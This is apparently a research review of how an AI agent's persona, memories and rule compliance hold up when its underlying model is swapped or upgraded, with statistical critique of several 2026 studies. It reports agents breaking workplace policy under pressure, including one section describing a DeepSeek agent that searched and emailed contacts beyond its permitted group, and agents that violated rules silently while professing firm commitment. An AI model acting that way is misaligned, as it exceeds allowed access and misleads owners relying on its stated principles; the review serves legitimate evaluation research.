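- **Baseline:** the agent has the persona and memories.
- **Reload:** the same agent runs again in a fresh session, which gives a measure of replication variation.
- **Naked:** the agent has neither persona nor memories, but keeps its role and the rules.
- **Anchored:** an extra paragraph tells the agent that its backend was recently updated, that its identity and values are unchanged, and that it should return to them if it notices itself drifting.

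Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of 12 regulated fields in PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance. They presented each scenario without pressure and with three kinds of pressure: urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule doesn't really apply. Each of these four variants came in two versions, one with the rules alone and one with an explicit order to follow them, for a total of 96 items. They ran each item five times in each of four conditions on three models, which gave 5,760 runs, or 480 for each model in each condition.

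Every run had three turns. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then read the scenario and chose from a list of options, and finally answered a user who pushed back. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the opening statement from 1 to 5 for commitment to the rules and checked the agent's choices against a list of compliant options. The compliance rates below are for the choice after the pushback.

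### Compliance on the three models

The table gives compliance in percent and changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The naked rates for GLM and DeepSeek are calculated from the published differences, and some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | GLM | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked | 94.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Baseline | 93.8 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Effect of persona and memories | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |
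| Difference on reload | −0.5 (−3.4 to +2.3) | +0.2 (−2.9 to +3.1) | −0.8 (−2.5 to +0.8) |
| Effect of anchoring | +1.5 (−1.3 to +4.3) | −0.6 (−3.5 to +2.1) | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.7) |

At baseline, the agent's compliance rate was 3.3 points higher on Gemma than on GLM (0.7 to 6.2) and 2.5 points higher on Gemma than on DeepSeek (0.1 to 5.3). DeepSeek was 0.7 points above GLM (−1.8 to 3.5). Because all the rates are near 100%, the relative difference is clearer in violations. The agent broke policy in 6.2% of runs on GLM, more than twice the 2.9% on Gemma.

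Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they had corrected for the three pairwise comparisons, the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek would no longer be significant, and the gap between Gemma and GLM would be borderline.

None of this showed in what the agent said beforehand. Its commitment scored 4 or 5 in every run on every model, even without the persona, and the baseline averages were between 4.90 and 4.98. As in other comparisons of self-report with behavior, an owner who only asked the agent about its principles would have noticed nothing. Asking may also have affected the results, because the agent's promise was still in the conversation when the scenario arrived. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models act more consistently with their own statements when they can still read them, so the promise could have raised compliance in all four conditions and made the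 models look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

### Did GLM and DeepSeek preserve the agent's identity?

Kang and colleagues conclude that swapping between GLM and DeepSeek preserved the agent's identity, because the difference was not significant and fell within replication variation. The second reason is weak, because the gap of 0.7 points is larger than the reload difference on either model (0.5 and 0.2). But each reload difference compares only two batches of runs, and its interval extends about three points either way, so it is a poor basis for judging a gap this small.

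An equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a fixed margin, suits the claim better. Kang and colleagues did not run one, so the following calculation is our own, from their published interval:

- half the width of the 95% interval: (3.5 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 2.65
- standard error: 2.65 ÷ 1.96 = 1.35
- half the width of the 90% interval: 1.35 × 1.645 = 2.2
- 90% interval: 0.7 ± 2.2, or about −1.5 to +2.9

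The two models barely pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2. The published interval is slightly asymmetric, and rescaling its two sides separately puts the upper limit at 3.05, so the models would fail with the 3-point margin too.

A 3-point margin may be too wide for some owners. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare eight models with similar scores, with 3 points as a strict alternative, because a gap of 30 to 48 points separated those eight from another group of models. An owner is more concerned with how many extra violations a margin allows. If an agent breaks policy in 6% of cases, a rise of 3 points increases violations by half, which means 300 more a month for an agent that handles 10,000 such requests. An owner in a regulated business might well insist on a 1-point margin.

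Choosing a margin now is also a problem because the results are already known. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins derived from the data as bounds on the size of an effect, not as declarations of equivalence. By that standard, Kang's data roughly exclude a difference above 3 points, but they don't establish equivalence because nobody set that limit in advance.

The study was too small to show that the models' compliance rates were equivalent. Kang and colleagues had 480 runs per model, and those runs were not independent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the number of test items needed to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when two models are equal. At these compliance rates, the formula gives about 1,750 independent runs per model for a 2-point margin and nearly 800 for a 3-point margin. Pairing the models item by item can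 lower the requirement if they usually succeed and fail on the same items.

The result is also uncertain because the published rates leave out 80 runs in which the judge couldn't classify the final choice. GLM accounted for 60 of them, with 13 to 20 in each condition. In the worst case, where all of GLM's unclear baseline answers were violations, its compliance would be about 90 or 91%, which is 3 to 5 points below DeepSeek. The result would then no longer hold at a 3-point margin.

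Equal rates can also come from different decisions. GLM broke policy in roughly 29 baseline runs and DeepSeek in roughly 26, and Kang and colleagues don't report how much these overlap. One model might break policy mostly under pressure from deadlines and the other mostly under pressure from managers. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and task. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 pairings, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

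The most serious objection is that the persona and memory files had no measurable effect on either model. GLM scored 0.7 points higher than DeepSeek without them and 0.7 points lower with them. Because the two models behaved alike before they had the files, their similarity is hardly evidence for Kang and colleagues' suggestion that some pairs of models are compatible enough for external state to carry an identity from one to the other. The similarity does help an owner who wants to switch between them.

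### The persona worked on one model and not on another

Kang and colleagues also conclude that the effect of the persona and memories depends on the model, because the effect is significant on Gemma but not on GLM or DeepSeek. This is a common statistical mistake. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives the example of two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be chance. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 articles whose titles said that an effect differed between the sexes. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and compared whether the results were significant.

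The right test subtracts one effect from the other. Kang's figures allow an estimate, which is again our own calculation:

- interaction: 5.8 − (−0.2) = 6.0 points
- standard errors of the two effects, from their intervals: 1.38 and 1.33
- standard error of the interaction: √(1.38² + 1.33²) = 1.91
- 95% interval: 6.0 ± 3.7, or roughly 2 to 10

So the conclusion holds for this pair, although the published argument does not establish it. The estimate treats the two effects as independent, but both come from the same scenarios. If the persona tends to help in the same scenarios on both models, the true interval is somewhat narrower. The result would also remain statistically significant after a correction for testing three pairs of models. The same calculation for Gemma and DeepSeek gives 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 9.0, which would not be significant after that correction.

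This persona-by-model interaction is the strongest evidence in the study. Kang and colleagues define drift as the difference between two models that both have the persona, and some of that difference would exist without it. The interaction subtracts each model's baseline compliance, leaving the difference in how much the persona and memory files changed it. Gemma went from the least compliant of the three models without the files to the most compliant with them.

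An interaction of this kind can arise when a model is already at the limit of the scale and has no room to improve. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 models choose job interview questions from a list that included unlawful ones, such as whether an applicant plans to marry. When the prompt contained memos pressing for personal information, a detailed instruction to obey employment law lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unlawful questions from 36.9% to 1.2%. The instruction barely changed the results of several Claude models because they already chose almost no unlawful questions.

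GLM's compliance had room to improve. On Gemma, the persona and memories cut violations by two thirds, from 8.8% of runs to 2.9%. The same proportional cut would have raised GLM's compliance by 4 points, but the upper limit of the interval for GLM is 2.3 points.

The difference is much larger on a harder task. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), two of whom also created PACT, had twelve models choose a supplier under an environmental regulation. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to follow the law whatever the user asked, then applied nine kinds of pressure. With weak enforcement or none, the line raised compliance by an average of 76 points on Grok 4.1 Fast and 7 points on GLM 4.7 Flash, an older relative of the GLM model in Kang's study. GLM 4.7 Flash complied only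 8% of the time without the line, so it had plenty of room to improve.

In the factor model, this looks like unequal loadings, with firmness affecting the compliance score on Gemma but hardly at all on GLM. That reading assumes the persona made the agent equally firm on both models. The persona may instead have made the agent firmer only on Gemma, in which case the loadings could be equal. Data from a single persona can't distinguish between these explanations.

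The owner of this agent can leave that question open because they care about compliance. But they can't measure the gap between the models once and apply the same correction to every specification, because the gap can change direction. Gemma complied 3.3 points more often than GLM with one set of files and 2.8 points less often without them.

Another of Kang's comparisons, the "substrate dominance" test, misses this problem. It checks whether the agent on its new model is closer to the agent on the old model or to the new model without the files. In a move from GLM to Gemma, the new agent is 3.3 points from the old one and 5.8 from Gemma without the files. The test counts this as "state dominance", which sounds like success, but Gemma without the files was only 2.6 points from the old agent. The files moved Gemma past the GLM agent's level and left it, if anything, slightly further away on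 the other side.

### Which part of the files helped Gemma

The persona and memories helped Gemma most when somebody argued that the rule didn't apply, raising compliance by 10.0 points (3.3 to 18.3). The gain was 6.7 points under urgency, 4.1 without added pressure and 2.5 under pressure from a manager. Kang and colleagues suggest that memories of resisting pressure protect the agent against attacks on a rule's legitimacy.

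The pattern gives this idea little support. The first memory is about refusing a manager, the kind of pressure where the files helped least. Each figure comes from only 24 items, and the intervals overlap heavily. The naked condition removes both the persona and the memories, so the whole gain might come from the sentence about rules.

Another experiment suggests that separating persona from memory would be worthwhile. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents but left each agent's persona prompt in place. Each agent then behaved like the one whose memories it had received. In all 88 turns where these agents wrote out their reasoning, the style was closer to the other agent's than to their own earlier style. The histories were far longer than Kang's three short entries,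 so the relative influence of persona and memory may be different in a new agent.

### Telling the agent that it hasn't changed

The anchoring paragraph, which is like one an owner might add to SOUL.md after switching models, had no clear effect on any model. The intervals allow a gain of 4 points on GLM or a loss of 3.5 on Gemma, so the result rules out a large improvement but not smaller effects.

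Kang and colleagues looked for higher compliance on each model, but an instruction to stay the same could also succeed by making the models more alike. Taken at face value, the changes in the table lower Gemma's compliance to 95.7% and raise GLM's to 95.3%, which shrinks the gap between them from 3.3 points to 0.4. If the two changes are treated as independent, the reduction is 2.9 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to +6.4. The reduction could be due to chance, and the test would be worth repeating with more scenarios.

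The test of this instruction was also artificial. The agent on GLM had never run on Gemma, and the paragraph gave it no examples of how it used to decide beyond the same three memories. An owner could supply actual decisions from the old model to give the new one something more definite to match.

### How much twelve scenarios can show

Kang and colleagues ran every item five times at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little randomness, so the repeated runs add less information than new items would. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, but don't say whether they resampled runs or items. The widths of the intervals suggest that they resampled items. If the 480 runs were treated as independent, Gemma's baseline interval would be about 3.0 points wide, but the published one is 3.9.

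But the items are not independent of one another either, because they are 12 scenarios with eight variants each. A model that misreads the rule in one scenario may fail all eight of its variants. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can make standard errors up to three times as large. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), even standard errors corrected in the usual way are too small when there are few groups of questions, and there are only 12 here.

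Suppose the true standard errors are one and a half times those implied by the published intervals. The 90% interval for GLM and DeepSeek would then run from −2.6 to +4.0, too wide to show equivalence within 3 points. The interval for the interaction between Gemma and GLM would run from 0.4 to 11.6, barely excluding zero. If the errors were three times as large, it would include zero. Using five scenarios from each field instead of one would help reduce this uncertainty, but more runs of the same items wouldn't help much.

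Using only one judge matters less here than in most persona studies, because the judge mainly had to identify which option the agent chose. It may still have found some models' answers easier to interpret than others', as GLM's share of the unclear answers suggests. Okamoto and colleagues used a check that takes little effort and would fit this design. They had two more models extract the choices from a random sample, and found no case in which both disagreed with the first model.

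### Harder pressure and other values

Every compliance rate was above 90%, so these scenarios may have been too easy to show how the three models differ. The supplier experiment also included Gemma 4 31B, which always complied when the system prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers. Its compliance fell to 48% when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small, and to 32% when the prompt mentioned only that a regulation existed and gave no fine. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time in all three cases. The firmest model in Kang's study is therefore not firm in general, and a model swap that looks safe in one kind of scenario may not be safe in another.

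In the interview study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose no unlawful questions when given only a job's title and duties. When a memo presented personal topics as company policy, Gemini's share of unlawful questions rose to 63.4%, while Opus showed no measurable increase. An owner who compared the two models only on routine requests would have missed this difference.

Multiple-choice answers don't show the steps before a decision. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a simulated Hong Kong asset manager where a DeepSeek agent could search a contact database and send emails. Its system prompt allowed it to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. After six messages from a manager who wanted bigger numbers, the agent had searched beyond the permitted group in all 15 runs. It emailed people outside the group in four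 of them, so a test that scored only the emails would have missed the other 11. When the prompt left out the limits, the agent emailed people outside the group in 13 of 15 runs. Kang's persona and memories might likewise have mattered more if the rules had appeared nowhere else.

Nobody scored two of the four principles in Kang's own persona, which are to explain refusals and to document reasoning. Okamoto and colleagues found that such qualities can vary separately from compliance. They counted how often each model broke the regulation without mentioning it. The share of these silent violations ranged from 1.6% to 7.4%, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant.

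Testing values other than rule-following would also be a harder test of the persona, because developers already train models to follow rules and all three complied more than 90% of the time without the files. A character who is blunt with customers, or who puts a colleague's privacy ahead of a manager's curiosity, may have to override a model's habits. Some scenarios should have no written rule, so that the agent has to weigh honesty against kindness, for example. Others should contain a legitimate exception, because an agent that always takes the strictest option would probably get a perfect score on Kang's items but be unhelpful in an office.

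At least one other persona should call for the opposite behavior. If a lenient assistant and a strict one complied equally often on GLM, the owner would know that this part of the files had no effect on GLM. With the strict persona alone, GLM's 93.8% could be mistaken for an effect of the persona.

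## Memory written by one model and read by another

Kang and colleagues gave all three models the same three prewritten memories. Most real agents write their own memories, so after a model swap the new model reads notes that the old one wrote. The files are identical before and after the swap, but the old model may have left out something the new one needs, or used a shorthand that the new one interprets differently.

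In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this effect for facts. They scripted 48 artificial histories of an agent's work and wrote 160 questions about each, covering simple facts, values that changed over time, contradictions and chains of several facts. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't have learned them in training and a program could score them exactly. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote memories of every history, then answered questions using their own memories and the other model's.

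### Four ways to store a history

Goyal and Ray compared four common formats:

- **Raw history:** the model reads the complete transcript every time.
- **Retrieved chunks:** a program cuts the transcript into pieces and gives the model the eight that best match each question.
- **Written notes:** a model condenses the history into prose within a size limit.
- **Fixed-schema records:** a model fills in records that all have the same form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday".

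Only notes and records depend on which model wrote them, because the other two formats keep the original text. An OpenClaw agent's MEMORY.md file is closest to notes.

To measure what survives a swap, Goyal and Ray compare the new model's accuracy using the old model's memory with its accuracy using memory it wrote itself:

retained performance = (accuracy with inherited memory − chance) ÷ (accuracy with own memory − chance)

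The answers are random codes, so guessing would almost never produce a correct one. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, a ratio of 0.72. Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own notes and 47.5% from Qwen's, a ratio of 1.26. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better with the inherited notes than with its own.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

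The table gives the percentage of correct answers from written notes.

| Notes written by | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Llama's accuracy was 9.91 percentage points higher when it read Qwen's notes instead of its own, and Qwen's was 13.28 points lower when it read Llama's. When the models swapped fixed-schema records, accuracy changed by an average of 0.04 points. Llama scored about 85% and Qwen about 99%, whichever model had filled in the records.

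The rows of the table show what an owner would notice right after swapping models. Qwen did much better than Llama with the complete transcript, scoring 91% against 71%. But an agent that moved from Llama to Qwen and kept its notes would fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, while one that moved from Qwen to Llama would stay at about 47%. The owner would therefore see a loss from the upgrade and almost none from the downgrade, mainly because of which model had written the notes.

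Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray predicted that notes would lose more than 5 points of retained performance, averaged over both directions. Overall, the notes lost about 28% in one direction and gained about 26% in the other, which nearly cancel. Averaging the results calculated separately for each history gave a gain of 1.5 points, so the prediction failed. A later, unplanned equivalence test placed the average within 5 points of zero. This average is of no use to an owner, who moves in one direction only and would see a large change in either.

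The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that Qwen wrote better notes. In a preliminary check on other histories, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite being slightly longer. Using the other model's notes therefore left Qwen with less of the evidence than its own notes would have, and Llama with more.

The fixed-schema records succeeded partly because Goyal and Ray designed the schema from the same fields they used to generate the histories, so every fact had a place. An owner can more easily make a field for a customer's delivery address than for how that customer likes to hear bad news.

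### Where the facts were lost

To find out where answers were lost, Goyal and Ray removed the search step by giving the reading model the notes that should contain the answer. They then gave it the original passage instead. Averaged over the pairs of models, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 45.2% with the right notes, and to 91.9% with the original passage. About 80% of the shortfall from perfect accuracy therefore arose when a model wrote the notes. With retrieved chunks, 81% of the shortfall arose because the search failed to find the right passage.

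The missing evidence doesn't explain the whole loss, since Llama's notes kept almost two thirds of the evidence in the preliminary check. But the main experiment had a tighter size limit, and a question that combines several facts can't be answered if one is missing. Unfamiliar phrasing seems less important, because Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.2 points when it rewrote Llama's notes in its own style.

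Rewriting the notes was no better as a repair. Without the original history, neither model reached 90% of the accuracy it got from notes it had written from scratch, in any of the 48 histories. Llama had already averaged above that target with Qwen's unedited notes, so rewriting apparently made them worse. With access to the original history, Qwen reached the target in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama still never reached it, because every attempt hit the limit on output length. An owner who keeps the transcripts can at least try to rebuild the notes after switching models, although stored transcripts are also a privacy risk.

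An agent that searches its memory can also forget things when its language model and files stay the same. The search depends on an embedding model, which turns each chunk of memory and each question into a list of numbers so that a program can compare them. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model to its next version. Reprocessing all the chunks with the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but reprocessing only half of them raised it by 5.0. The software reported no error because both versions produce lists of the same length.

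In coding, passing memories between models seems to do less harm. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 as coding agents. The agents consistently did better with another model's memories than with none, though each did best with its own. Much of what they passed on was general advice about the test environment, which probably depends less on exact details than random codes do.

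Goyal and Ray used two models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model might leave out much less. Their experiment also measured only recall of facts. A new model could recall every code and still be more willing than the old one to bend a rule. Notes could also record that the agent refused a manager's request but omit its reason, which is the part that would guide the next decision.

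### Companions that change without a swap

To judge how a new model affects an agent's character, we first need to know how much that character changes when the model stays the same. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (2026) measures this for AI companions, chatbots that people talk to repeatedly for company. Its test, ANCHOR, consists of 2,008 simulated conversations with 27 personas on four models, using three kinds of generated memory. The researchers looked for "persona collapse", the loss of a companion's role, boundaries, values or style, and for "behavioral drift", in which these erode gradually or come and go.

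One part of the test uses a 102-item questionnaire and ratings of individual replies to check whether the companion still acts out its persona. The other part uses 110 multiple-choice questions to check whether it can follow how the relationship has developed. Accuracy on those questions averaged 44.4%, and on the ones about the user's state it was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. No kind of memory consistently solved either problem.

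How well companions kept their persona on the questionnaire depended on the model and the aspect of the persona. The questionnaire results also disagreed with the ratings of the companions' replies, and the results changed with the choice of evaluator. The conversations were synthetic, so the rates may differ with real users. Still, if an owner compares an agent in March with the same agent on a new model in June, the differences may come from three months of drift instead of the new model. Keeping a copy on the old model over the same period, with the same conversations, would show how much of the change is drift.

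### A persona in the history but not in the instructions

An agent can lose its persona even when its conversation history is full of replies written in that persona. This happened in February 2026 to Paul, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its owner through Discord, a chat service. After a series of "heartbeats" (automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for tasks), it denied having access to Discord and spoke of Paul as somebody else. David Fraile Navarro, who reconstructed the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had caused the failure. But when he kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, he saw no failures in 46 attempts, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

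The cause was that the software sent the persona specification only on the first turn. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as another person or not recognizing the chat channel. None of the 20 sessions failed when the software sent the specification on every turn. One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and 15 made it no more likely. But none of 20 agents lost the character when a persona-rich conversation with a person came before the first turn without the specification. The conversation history could therefore maintain the persona for a while, depending on its content.

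Contradicting the agent, as the owner had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases, and the recovery was often superficial. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 that had received the persona on every turn did. He chose this classification after the original categories proved ambiguous, but those categories gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

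The question tests only which name the agent claims, not how it treats its owner or its rules, and every session ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment does show that this model could have Paul's earlier conversation in its context and still not continue as Paul. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a second model taking over the history, but an owner who swaps models would be wise to check that the new one receives the persona on every turn, including automatic ones. OpenClaw now sends the persona every turn by default but keeps the old behavior as an option.

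### Exchanging persona and memory

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* offers a way to compare how much persona text and memory each contribute to behavior. The researchers ran a simulated social network of 50 agents on Qwen3.5-122B and added one with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved copies of the agents at intervals and gave each copy a set of 40 tasks. They then used the results to calculate each agent's distance from the typical agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme score.

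Ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. The researchers then made two kinds of mixture with each of 20 ordinary agents:

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

The persona alone or the memory alone moved an agent more than halfway. Memory had a small, statistically significant advantage (90% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06), but the difference was within 0.075 in an equivalence test. However, all 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, and a character with a less extreme outlook might leave fewer traces in its notes.

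An agent's persona, such as an authoritarian one, affects what it records in memory and how it phrases those notes. The notes are therefore partly a second copy of the persona specification, with examples. After a model swap, they could help by showing the new model how the character used to behave. They could also preserve habits of the old model that the owner never asked for.

When the researchers also swapped conversation histories and let the agents keep running in the network, the effects were sometimes large. One agent addressed 1,148 messages to others in a day when given an outgoing agent's memories and history, compared with 53 when it kept its own. The agent that received the authoritarian agent's history did nothing for 24 hours, but the authoritarian agent had already fallen silent, which weakens this evidence.

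These exchanges all took place on one model. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran the same 50 personas on other models, each time starting with empty memories, and counted how many of 49 possible contacts an agent kept up for at least seven hours in a row. The average was 3.2 on Qwen, 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The GLM and Gemini figures come from a single run each, but the gap is very large. Agents that differ this much in how many contacts they keep up will also have very different things to remember.

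A swap may therefore change an agent in two stages. On the first day, the new model reads only the old model's notes, which may preserve the agent's character. After some months, the new model has written most of the entries itself. A tester could check for this effect by having both models keep the agent's memory over the same events, then running each model with each set of notes, as Goyal and Ray did for facts. If the new model refuses 80% of improper refunds with the old model's notes and 60% with its own, a test on the day of the swap will miss the later drop in refusals.

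### Memory designed for a change of model

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, try to make an agent's notes portable between models by training two small language models to rewrite them. One rewrites each new entry as it goes into storage, and the other rewrites stored entries for the model about to read them. Both receive a profile of the model concerned. In one example, Gemini received facts about two film directors as a table, while Claude received the same facts as a chain of evidence.

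On three sets of questions that require combining several facts, Rosetta Memory scored higher than every alternative tested. On the largest set, it scored 65.8 out of 100, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, and the best alternative scored 55.2. Removing the program that rewrites new entries lowered the score to 45.5, while removing the one that adapts them for the reader lowered it to 60.4. This fits Goyal and Ray's finding that most of the damage happens during writing, though on another set the two programs mattered about equally. The advantage mostly held with models that had played no part in training.

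The test sets are small, with 62 to 159 questions, and none of the questions is about character. Rosetta Memory might harm a persona. In the film example, it removed the first model's uncertainty and its remark about what to look up next. Removing these makes sense for birth dates, but an agent's owner may want to keep its hesitations and asides.

Other designs target character directly. *ZifaMem* (2026) sorts a companion's conversations into session summaries, memories of particular episodes and a profile of the user. This raised emotional intelligence scores by 11.4% (confidence interval 6.3 to 17.1%) compared with giving the model the whole raw history. A language model did the scoring. The figure also pools four underlying models, so one of them may have gained little.

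*AI YOU Town* (2026) tested a "memory anchor" that the program renews at intervals. On three of four models, agents' personality traits drifted less with the anchor than with an initial persona prompt and the full history during 100-turn games of Werewolf, in which players accuse and deceive one another. Measured drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008 on GPT-4o-mini but rose slightly on the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.013 to 0.015. Reani and colleagues had found that Gemini held a sarcastic persona over 100 turns while GPT-4o-mini lost most of it, so the anchor may help most on models that tend to lose their persona.

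Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, go furthest in treating continuity as something outside the model. Their system, ARPM, stores background knowledge separately from past conversations, presents retrieved material in chronological order, and has the model check that evidence before answering. They passed a persona from one model to another while regularly clearing the conversation, and report fairly high continuity with general-purpose models. The choice of model still mattered, because some small models didn't follow the checking procedure and models built for role-play drifted into theatrical replies.

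The evidence for ARPM depends heavily on the scoring method. In a 50-round recall test with a lot of irrelevant material, automatic rules counted 44% of the answers as correct and manual review counted 80%. Judging whether a persona has persisted is harder than judging recall, and would need raters who don't know which model wrote the reply.

ARPM also favors recent memories. It multiplies each memory's relevance score by

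exp(−rounds ÷ 20) × exp(−hours ÷ 168)

where "rounds" and "hours" measure the memory's age. A memory that is one week and 20 rounds old keeps about 14% of its score. The day an agent first refused its manager could soon rank below a barely relevant remark from yesterday, and a new model would never read about it. An owner who wants that refusal to guide the next model should copy it into the persona specification.

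## Behavior changes between versions of the same model

An owner who always buys from one developer still changes models with every upgrade, and a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Version drift is a change in behavior between releases or dates of a model sold under one name or line. If this drift is usually small, owners can accept upgrades within a line with little testing and focus their testing on moves to another developer's model.

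Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes between model versions in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large differences on several of them. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Much of that fall came from a change in output format. The June version put markers around its code so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the test tried to run the markers as part of the program. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out soon after the study appeared. The format change was still a problem for anyone whose software ran the code directly. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that a test of whether GPT-4 could recognize prime numbers contained only primes. The March version nearly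 always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often one version's answers changed when they asked it again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a figure, a reader can't tell how much of a difference between versions is variation that would appear even if the same version were asked twice.

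### Three generations of four open model lines

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested whether a model's score still holds for the next release in its line. They used three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, for a total of 12 open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters each. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three prompt wordings. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test whether it relies on stereotypes, and ToxiGen tests whether it recognizes toxic statements. XSTest tests whether it distinguishes harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful.

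Each of the four lines has two steps between generations, so the five benchmarks give 40 changes in score. The average absolute change was 8.0 percentage points. The newer model scored lower in 19 of them (47.5%). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three Qwen models, which all have 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
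| BBQ | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| ToxiGen | 71.3 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| XSTest | 74.2 | 65.5 | 63.7 |

The BBQ score rose by 24 points with one release and fell by 22 with the next, so a comparison of only the first and third generations would show almost no change. Qwen was the least steady model line, with an average change of 11.3 points, compared with 3.7 for Mistral.

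In the published scores, neighboring generations of one model line differ almost as much as models from different developers. The average difference is 8.0 points between neighboring generations and about 8.7 points between models from different lines with the same generation number. This comparison is rough because generation numbers don't correspond to the same release dates across lines.

Some of the changes may again be in format. One of the three wordings asks the model to reason first, and the scoring program then takes the last option letter in the reply. But replies stop after 64 tokens, so a wordier release could run out of space before answering, and the program might score a letter the model had only mentioned while reasoning.

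### How much change would noise alone produce?

Two equally good models would rarely get the same score on 200 questions. To estimate how much scores would differ by chance, Fan and colleagues assumed that accuracy stays the same across the generations of a model line. For each line, benchmark and wording, they pooled the answers of all three generations into a single rate of correct answers, then used that rate to simulate new scores for each generation. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average change was 2.2 points, and it exceeded 3.3 points in only about one repetition in a thousand.

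A rough calculation shows where the 2.2 comes from, assuming a model gets half the questions right:

- standard deviation of one score: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 points
- after averaging three wordings: 3.5 ÷ √3 = 2.0
- difference between two generations: 2.0 × √2 = 2.9
- average size of that difference, ignoring direction: 2.9 × 0.8 = 2.3

The second step is weak because it assumes that each of the three wordings used new questions, when all three used the same 200. If a model gets the same questions right in every wording, averaging across wordings removes no noise, and the expected change rises to about 4 points. Using the same questions for every generation lowers the expected change, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the next. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the individual answers, so nobody can calculate the correct figure from their data. They sensibly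 present the ratio of 3.6 between observed and expected change as a description, not a significance test. Even if the expected change were 4 points, the observed change would be twice as large.

The noise in this reference comes from which 200 questions were sampled, not from variation between repeated runs. The models always chose their most probable token, so running one again would give nearly the same answers.

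The result applies to small models that Fan and colleagues compressed to run on modest hardware. A new generation can differ in size, training data and dialogue format, so the study doesn't show what caused the changes. Size alone doesn't explain them, because the average change was still 7.7 points across the five steps that kept the same parameter count.

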